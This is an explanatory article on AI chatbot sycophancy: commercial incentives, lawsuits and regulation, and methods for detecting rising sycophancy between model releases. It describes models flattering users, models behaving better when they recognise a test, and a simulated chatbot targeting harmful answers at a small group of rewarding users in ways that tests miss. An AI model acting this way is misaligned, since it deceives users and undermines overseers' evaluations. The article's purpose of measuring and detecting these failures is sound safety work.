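In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and immediately cut off access to the old model. It described GPT-5 as less effusively agreeable. Platformer considered GPT-5 clearly better at coding and creative writing, but reported a large backlash that week. Some users called the new model cold, and one wrote to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that the upgrade had killed off a friend. Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

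The protest shows that some people valued GPT-4o enough to complain publicly, and restoring it for subscribers suggests OpenAI thought some would pay for it. But the protest doesn't show that they wanted inaccurate answers, because they had lost a familiar tone along with the flattery, and OpenAI had given them no time to adjust. It also doesn't show how many users felt this way, since people content with GPT-5 had no reason to protest.

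In April, by contrast, users had mocked the sycophantic update. A company can therefore lose goodwill both by flattering people too much and by stopping the flattery. Its safest commercial choice may be a chatbot that agrees a little too often, because users favor mild agreement in comparisons and it isn't obvious enough for them to mock.

By mid-October, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers can now choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". People who want frankness can ask for it, but those who most need a warning may choose the friendly version. Ratings would then come from people who have already selected the tone they like.

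### What happened when feeds gave up engagement

Video sites and social networks faced a similar choice before chatbots did, and some accepted a short-term loss. In 2012 YouTube stopped recommending videos mainly by clicks and began to favour watch time. Cristos Goodrow, then an engineering executive at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube later asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trained a model to predict the ratings of people who hadn't answered. It then gave more weight to time spent on videos with four or five stars than to other viewing time.

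Facebook also accepted a drop in use when it reduced the number of viral videos in its feed. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the changes had cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day. He expected the business to be stronger in the long term. But the company introduced other changes at the same time, including the points system that ended up rewarding anger, so it's impossible to tell from its later results whether showing fewer viral videos helped the business.

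Notifications provide a clearer example of a long-term gain. In 2022, Facebook's analysts described an experiment that sent some people only the few notifications most relevant to them. Their satisfaction improved. They visited the app less often at first, but over about a year their visits recovered and then rose, so a company that ended the test after a few weeks would have rejected the change.

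Sycophancy could follow the same pattern if people gradually lose trust in a chatbot that always agrees with them. But annoying notifications are easy to notice, while many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mistook agreement for fairness. To find out, a chatbot company would have to keep one group of users on a franker version for many months and accept any lost visits. That is difficult when it replaces its main model several times a year. None of the feed experiments tested whether users ended up with more accurate beliefs.

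### Letters and lawsuits

Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, and they suggest that regulators require audits before release. US state officials began applying pressure in December 2025, when attorneys general sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft (Attorneys General, 2025). The letter had 42 signatories, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

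The letter directly addresses training on ratings. It warns that giving human feedback too much influence, for example by rewarding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, can make a model more sycophantic. It then makes 16 requests, with a deadline of 16 January 2026 for companies to commit to them. These are the requests closest to the commercial problem:

- Keep decisions about model safety separate from the pursuit of revenue.
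- Tie the performance measures of staff and leaders to safety, instead of only to user growth or revenue.
- Train the people who rate answers to recognise sycophantic and delusional outputs.
- Let independent auditors examine the models, and let outside researchers publish their findings without the company's approval.
- Publish the specific changes made to training data and tests after detecting sycophantic outputs.

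In their letter, the attorneys general did not ask companies to stop training on users' ratings or to disclose how much weight they give those ratings. A company could therefore accept every request and still train on ratings. The letter was also not a court order, although the attorneys general warned that companies might already be breaking state laws.

Few companies replied publicly to the attorneys general. In California Insider's *Tech companies should curb sycophantic and delusional AI outputs, attorneys general say*, OpenAI said it shared the officials' concerns and was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress, but it did not mention revenue or ratings. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies did not respond.

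Lawsuits have made stronger claims. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), a man who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities alleges that OpenAI and Altman knowingly designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" and says that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, increased users' engagement. It accuses OpenAI and Altman of putting growth ahead of users' safety.

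The same complaint cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" to users about ten times as often as "no", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. This is weak evidence of sycophancy by itself, because many users make reasonable requests or are right.

Later in June, OpenAI confirmed it was cooperating with an investigation by several states (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). A subpoena from New York covered how the company maintains user engagement, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, which cites the *Journal*. A subpoena can force a company to produce internal documents, so the investigation might reveal the weights that OpenAI has not published.

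Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states are suing under consumer protection laws, an approach that had already won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

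The central dispute is whether OpenAI chose sycophancy or caused it by accident. The company has described the April 2025 behaviour as an unintended result of training. The reported staff warnings and the memo on user signals suggest that it knew the risk and valued the growth, but do not show that it wanted sycophantic answers. Although these claims remain allegations, they give companies a financial reason to rely less on signals of what users like.

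### Which designs cost a company least

A safeguard takes labour and computing, and a company may lose users by adopting it. The table lists the designs described so far and what is publicly known about their use.

| Design | Main cost to the company | Known use in products |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight on ratings | Almost nothing to run, but the company may lose visits and useful complaints | OpenAI says it has limited their influence |
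| Sycophancy score in the reward | One automated judgement per answer | OpenAI, for GPT-5 |
| AI judges with written rules | Automated judgements and the work of writing the rules | Anthropic, which introduced the method, and others |
| Veto model | One automated judgement per rated conversation | None disclosed for user ratings |
| Outcome signals | Little if the product already records results, a lot otherwise | GitHub and Cursor, for code |
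| Expert raters | Many hours of skilled labour | OpenAI, for mental health conversations |
| Simulated hindsight | Several model calls per rating, and a realistic simulator | None disclosed |
| Penalty on preference changes | A model of how users change, and a large possible loss of engagement | None disclosed |

An automated judge has far lower running costs than experts. For the three million rated answers a week in the earlier example, an automated judge at one cent per answer would cost $30,000, while clinicians at $100 an hour would cost $25 million.

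Companies have generally adopted the designs with fewer of these drawbacks. Developers use automated scores and written rules, and coding companies use outcomes that their products already record. Simulated hindsight and penalties on preference changes are still research methods. Companies would probably be most reluctant to adopt the penalty, since it deliberately gives up engagement.

The pattern has two exceptions. A veto on harmful conversations would be cheap, but no major developer has described applying one to its users' ratings. Developers may do so privately, or they may have found it as unreliable as Williams and colleagues did. Expert review is expensive, but OpenAI used it for mental health conversations. It published the results in October 2025, two months after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company. The timing suggests that companies will pay for expensive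 safeguards on topics where a bad answer could get them sued, though it doesn't prove that legal pressure caused the spending, because OpenAI was already working with physicians before the lawsuit.

So far, companies have responded fastest to public embarrassment. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days of users' complaints and released a less agreeable model in August, four months before the attorneys general wrote their letter. Users don't complain about sycophancy they don't notice, so a company has much less commercial reason to look for it.

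## Detecting sycophancy that grows from one model update to the next

OpenAI checked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in four ways before releasing it. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff who knew the company's behaviour rules well also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

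Only the vibe checks produced a warning, with some expert testers saying the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test tracked sycophancy.

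The company released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call. The test was a poor tiebreaker because its measures included thumbs ratings, which the update had just added to the reward. A good result therefore partly showed that the training had worked as designed.

OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see the problem. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

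OpenAI then promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, can block a launch, even if the only evidence is a rough measurement or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.
- Release checks will include tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision, and some versions will go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
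- The company will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI did not say how large a rise in sycophancy would block a launch, or how it would measure one.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

A sycophancy score means little by itself because it depends on the prompts and the judge. To decide whether to release a new version, the developer needs to know how its sycophancy compares with that of the version people already use. The most direct method is to send both versions the same prompts, have one judge score all the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and compare the scores prompt by prompt.

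Testing both versions on the same prompts makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version gives sycophantic answers to 100 of 1,000 prompts and the new version to 120. If each version had received different prompts, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. With shared prompts, the developer might find that both versions were sycophantic on the same 90, the old version alone on 10, and the new version alone on 30. If the two were equally sycophantic, those 40 disagreements should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about once in 450 comparisons.

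The developer should choose the threshold for blocking a release before seeing the results. If only a statistically significant rise in sycophancy blocks a release, a smaller test makes it easier to release a more sycophantic model, because it is less likely to detect the rise. A safer rule blocks the release unless the test rules out a rise of more than, say, one percentage point. In the example, the rise is 2 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2, so the release would wait. If each version had failed 5 prompts that the other passed, the interval would run from −0.6 to 0.6 and the release could go ahead.

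Comparing each version only with its predecessor allows sycophancy to rise gradually. If the tests are large enough, ten releases that each add half a point could all pass this rule and together raise the rate by five points. A developer can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with one fixed older version.

### When the judge, the prompts or the system prompt change

Developers replace their judge models as better ones appear, and a new judge can change the score even when the chatbot hasn't changed. To check for this, a developer can keep the old version's answers and re-mark them with the new judge. The developer can also test each judge on a fixed set of answers that people have marked. OpenAI did a similar check on its grader for factual errors in GPT-5 and found that it agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. Staff who looked at the disagreements found that the grader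 tended to spot errors better than the reviewers did, so a low agreement rate doesn't always mean that the judge is wrong.

A judge is also less useful for testing if it helped train the model. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5. xAI also lowers the reward when a language model detects sycophancy, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). If the same judge graded the release test, the model might already have learned what that judge overlooks. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 release, raises the concern that training against visible flattery will eventually make flattery harder for users to notice. Testing with a second judge that played no part in training would reduce this risk.

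A test can favour the new version if its prompts were chosen because the old version failed on them. OpenAI builds its hardest safety tests from cases in which its existing models gave poor answers (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Such cases help to find faults, but they can make comparisons between versions misleading. Suppose a chatbot randomly gives a sycophantic answer one time in five, whatever the prompt. The developer tries 1,000 prompts and keeps the 200 on which it failed. An identical model would fail on only about 40 of those 200, and so would seem to be 80% better. Running the old version again on the chosen prompts corrects this error. In practice some bias would remain, because the prompts would reflect the old version's particular weaknesses and not the new one's.

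Mistakes in a test can also make its scores hard to compare from one model to the next. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that a refusal test meant to cover six languages had run only the English prompts for earlier model cards. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI therefore describes the corrected results as not directly comparable with the previous ones.

Changing the system prompt can change the product without changing the model, as OpenAI's Sunday-night edit did. Testing without the production system prompt may not show what users get, but testing with it can't show whether the model or the prompt caused a change. Running both model versions under both prompts separates the effects. OpenAI considers system prompts less powerful than further training, so a more sycophantic model may still show it despite the system prompt. Some test accounts should also have saved memories, since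 Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short user profile raised inappropriate agreement.

### Replaying real conversations

Prompts written for a test may not resemble what people ask. To estimate how a new version will behave in use, OpenAI replays recent conversations. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it took people's conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, and replaced the last answer in each with one from GPT-5.5. An automatic grader then labelled the new answers. OpenAI has used this method to estimate rates of prohibited content and deception, and a developer could add a label for sycophancy.

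OpenAI calls this replay method experimental. When it replayed conversations with the same model that had originally answered, the estimated rates differed from those in the original conversations, sometimes by a lot. A replay also keeps the old version's earlier replies and regenerates only the last answer, so it can show that a new version would flatter someone in its next message, but not that it would gradually draw them into depending on it. For emotional reliance and mental health, OpenAI also uses simulated users who react to what the model writes, and grades every answer in the conversation.

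A capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a user. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The possibility of a test came up in Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra received 53% fewer flags for seriously unwanted actions than Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%, so test awareness did not seem to explain the improvement. The same check would be useful for sycophancy, although it can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down.

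After the replay, the developer can run a live A/B test and grade a random sample of real answers instead of counting clicks, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. The weakness is that small tests give imprecise estimates of rare problems. For its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI measured problems such as emotional reliance in small live tests and cautioned that the estimates had wide error bars.

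### What the main public tests capture

Public tests give outsiders a fixed way to measure sycophancy, but each covers different behaviours. The three that Yang and colleagues used are among the best known, and each test's scoring rules determine what kind of drift it could detect.

| Test | What the model faces | What counts as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Maths and medical questions, then rebuttals that escalate from simple disagreement to claimed expertise, an argument and a citation | Abandoning a correct answer |
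| Opinion test by Perez and colleagues (2022) | A user who describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research | Choosing the position that matches the user's beliefs |
| ELEPHANT | Requests for advice, statements with built-in assumptions, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong | Validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct advice, accepting a doubtful premise, or clearing a user whom the forum had blamed |

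SycEval calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one *regressive* and a change from wrong to right *progressive*. A developer should watch both, because a version that never changes its answer would make no regressive changes but would also ignore valid corrections.

The opinion test needs no correct answer, but some agreement is expected by chance, and a model may agree with a user for good reasons. The test also makes the model choose between two positions, while a chatbot in normal use can decline to take sides.

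ELEPHANT tests for sycophancy where there is no correct answer by comparing the model's responses with people's responses to the same requests. It also uses 1,591 pairs of posts that describe the same dispute from opposite sides. A model that tells both people they were not at fault has contradicted itself, whatever the right verdict is.

Of the three tests, ELEPHANT comes closest to measuring the kind of sycophancy that appeared in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. That version could have passed a test of school maths. Nobody has published its scores on all three tests, so this is an inference from what the tests measure.

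Scores on different tests can also move in opposite directions. Between the supervised and final versions of Tülu 3, an open model, the SycEval score fell by 5.2 points, the opinion score rose by 8.7 and the ELEPHANT score fell by 0.5. A developer using only SycEval would have reported an improvement and missed the increase on the opinion test.

### A lower score can hide the same influence

Tests like SycEval count how often the answer changes. As Yao and colleagues found in open models, that rate can fall just because a model holds its answers more firmly. They measure firmness as the lead of the model's own answer $\hat{a}$ over the suggested answer $x$:

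$$\text{gap} = \log p(\hat{a}) - \log p(x)$$

The *push* is the amount by which the user's claim reduces this gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a user's claim pushes a model 3 points toward the user's answer. An old version that favoured its own answer by a gap of 2 points would switch, and a new version with a gap of 4 would not. The new version would score better on the test even though the claim influenced both versions equally. On a harder question, where the new version's gap was also only 2, it would switch too. Advice about a relationship or a business plan may be closer to the hard questions than to school maths.

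Yao and colleagues deal with this by sorting the questions into five groups by gap and comparing models within each group. The method requires a fixed list of possible answers and access to the model's probabilities. Developers have that access to their own models, but outsiders usually can't get it for commercial chatbots.

### Scores that companies have published

Developers publish safety results in documents called system cards or model cards. The cards from OpenAI and xAI include the following sycophancy scores, where lower is better. Grok 4.1 has one version that reasons before answering and one that answers directly. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together.

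| New version | What the company measured | Earlier version | New version's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 main (August 2025) | Sycophancy score on fixed conversations | GPT-4o: 0.145 | 0.052 |
| GPT-5 thinking (August 2025) | Same test | GPT-4o: 0.145 | 0.040 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning (November 2025) | Rate of following a user's wrong suggestion | Grok 4: 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.1, direct (November 2025) | Same test | Grok 4: 0.07 | 0.23 |
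| Grok 4.20, single agent (April 2026) | Rate of changing an answer after a wrong suggestion | Grok 4: 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Grok 4.20, several agents (April 2026) | Same test | Grok 4: 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4.20, single agent (April 2026) | Rate of giving substantially different answers to users with opposite beliefs | Grok 4: 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4.20, several agents (April 2026) | Same test | Grok 4: 0.36 | 0.38 |
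| Grok 4.20, single agent (April 2026) | Rate of validating a user's delusions in simulated conversations | Grok 4.1: 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | Average drop in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | None given | 0.01% |
| Grok 4.6 | Same test | Grok 4.5: 0.01% | 0.04% |

The companies used different tests, so the table doesn't show how OpenAI's models rank against xAI's. Even within one company, only scores from the same test and settings are comparable. OpenAI cautions that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change.

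Grok 4.1 is the clearest published case of a release that became more sycophantic. In testing, the released model followed wrong suggestions about three times as often as Grok 4. xAI nevertheless wrote that training the model to be less sycophantic had reduced its sycophancy, which could be true if xAI was comparing it with Grok 4.1 before that training. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt, so the prompt could account for some of the increase if Grok 4 was tested without it.

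Five months later, xAI reported that Grok 4.20 was less sycophantic than Grok 4. It left Grok 4.1 out of that comparison, so a reader with only the newer model card would not have seen the rise and fall in between. Grok 4.20 changed its factual answers about half as often as Grok 4, but its answers to people with opposite beliefs differed about as much as before. For the second test, xAI took a real question, such as what the model thinks of UFO sightings, and added that the user did or did not believe in aliens.

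xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* introduced another measure, the average drop in accuracy when the prompt contains misleading information from the user. This isn't comparable with the earlier rates. If a model is already wrong and switches to the user's different wrong answer, the old measure counts a change but accuracy stays the same. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the score then rose from 0.01% to 0.04%. The increase is fourfold but amounts to three answers in 10,000. Both versions are so close to zero that this test can no longer show much about whether Grok is becoming more or less of a people-pleaser. A developer in this position needs harder prompts, and should run the previous version on them too.

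### The gaps after GPT-5

OpenAI gave no sycophancy score for GPT-5.1, released three months after GPT-5, but it did report on emotional reliance. Both GPT-5.1 models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the offline test. In live tests, the conversational model seemed slightly worse, with low statistical confidence, while the reasoning model was better, with high confidence. The offline test uses very long, difficult conversations that already contain bad answers from past models, so the offline and live results can differ without either being wrong. OpenAI released both models and said it was investigating.

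A model can also change without getting a new name, so comparing models only by name can miss large changes. OpenAI compared the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, with the one it launched on 3 October. According to the outside commentary *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* ("glazing" is slang for lavish flattery), the handling of potentially unsafe situations changed much more between those two versions than it did with the move to GPT-5.1.

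OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of emotional reliance with simulated users. That is encouraging, but a chatbot can avoid fostering emotional reliance and still praise a bad business plan.

Anthropic has reported large improvements, mostly in relative terms. According to a secondhand summary, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), the company measured 70% to 85% less sycophancy in its Claude 4.5 models than in Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic later described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The phrase suggests the opposite fault, discouraging people too readily, which a test that counts only flattery would reward.

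No sycophancy score has been found for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the two companies' newest models, so the published figures can't show whether either is more or less sycophantic than its predecessor.

### Tests by outsiders

Independent researchers can avoid the problem of changing methods by running the same test on many versions. Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues could do this because the developers of the open models they studied had released copies from successive stages of training. A version of a commercial chatbot may disappear before anyone has tested it. The sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, was the main version for less than a week. Outsiders also usually test through a programming interface, without the system prompt and memories that shape answers in the app.

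Users' impressions fill some of the gap, but they are unreliable for detecting small changes. In September 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* described Reddit users as divided over whether chatbots had become less sycophantic. Newer versions felt less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but the article raises the possibility that the flattery has just become harder to spot. Casual users can't tell, because they rarely see how the chatbot would have answered someone with the opposite view.

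### How an average can hide a targeted rise

Even a careful developer can miss a harmful change if it affects few people. According to Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

The effect is stronger when the group is smaller. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to give harmful answers to the 2% of users who rewarded them, and standard sycophancy tests did not reveal it. Suppose an update does the same to a real chatbot. Bad answers to 2% of users rise from 5% to 60%, and the rate for everyone else stays at 5%. The overall rate after the update is

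$$0.98 \times 5\% + 0.02 \times 60\% = 6.1\%$$

The standard formula for the number of conversations needed per version, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates before and after the update. For all users, the rates are 0.05 and 0.061:

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{0.0475 + 0.0573}{0.011^2} \approx 6{,}800$$

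For the affected group alone, they are 0.05 and 0.60:

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{0.0475 + 0.24}{0.55^2} \approx 7.5$$

The formula is only approximate for such small samples, and Fisher's exact test, which suits them better, needs 13 conversations per version. A developer who looked at the right group would need about one five-hundredth as many conversations as one who looked at everyone.

Even 6,800 conversations might not be enough, because switching judges can change the overall rate by the same amount. If a new judge wrongly flagged 1.2% of the acceptable answers that the old one had passed, the overall rate would also rise by about 1.1 points. The 55-point rise in the affected group is far too large for a slightly stricter judge to explain.

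The affected users are hard to find. A filter for vulnerable or approval-seeking users doesn't have to be accurate. If only half the users it selected were affected, the rate among those selected would rise from 5% to 32.5%, and the formula would give 28 conversations per version. If one in ten were affected, it would give about 370. But Williams and colleagues also trained a model to target users by their favourite colour, and no tester would think to filter for that.

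A developer could instead divide all users into many groups, by topic, writing style or what the chatbot remembers about them, and test each one. With 50 groups, the usual 5% significance level would produce two or three false alarms even if nothing had changed. A stricter level of 0.1% prevents most of these but raises the required sample to about 25 conversations per group. That makes 1,250 conversations per version, less than a fifth of the number needed for the overall comparison. This method works only if the affected users mostly fall into the same group, so it would help to divide users in several ways and check any alarm on new conversations.
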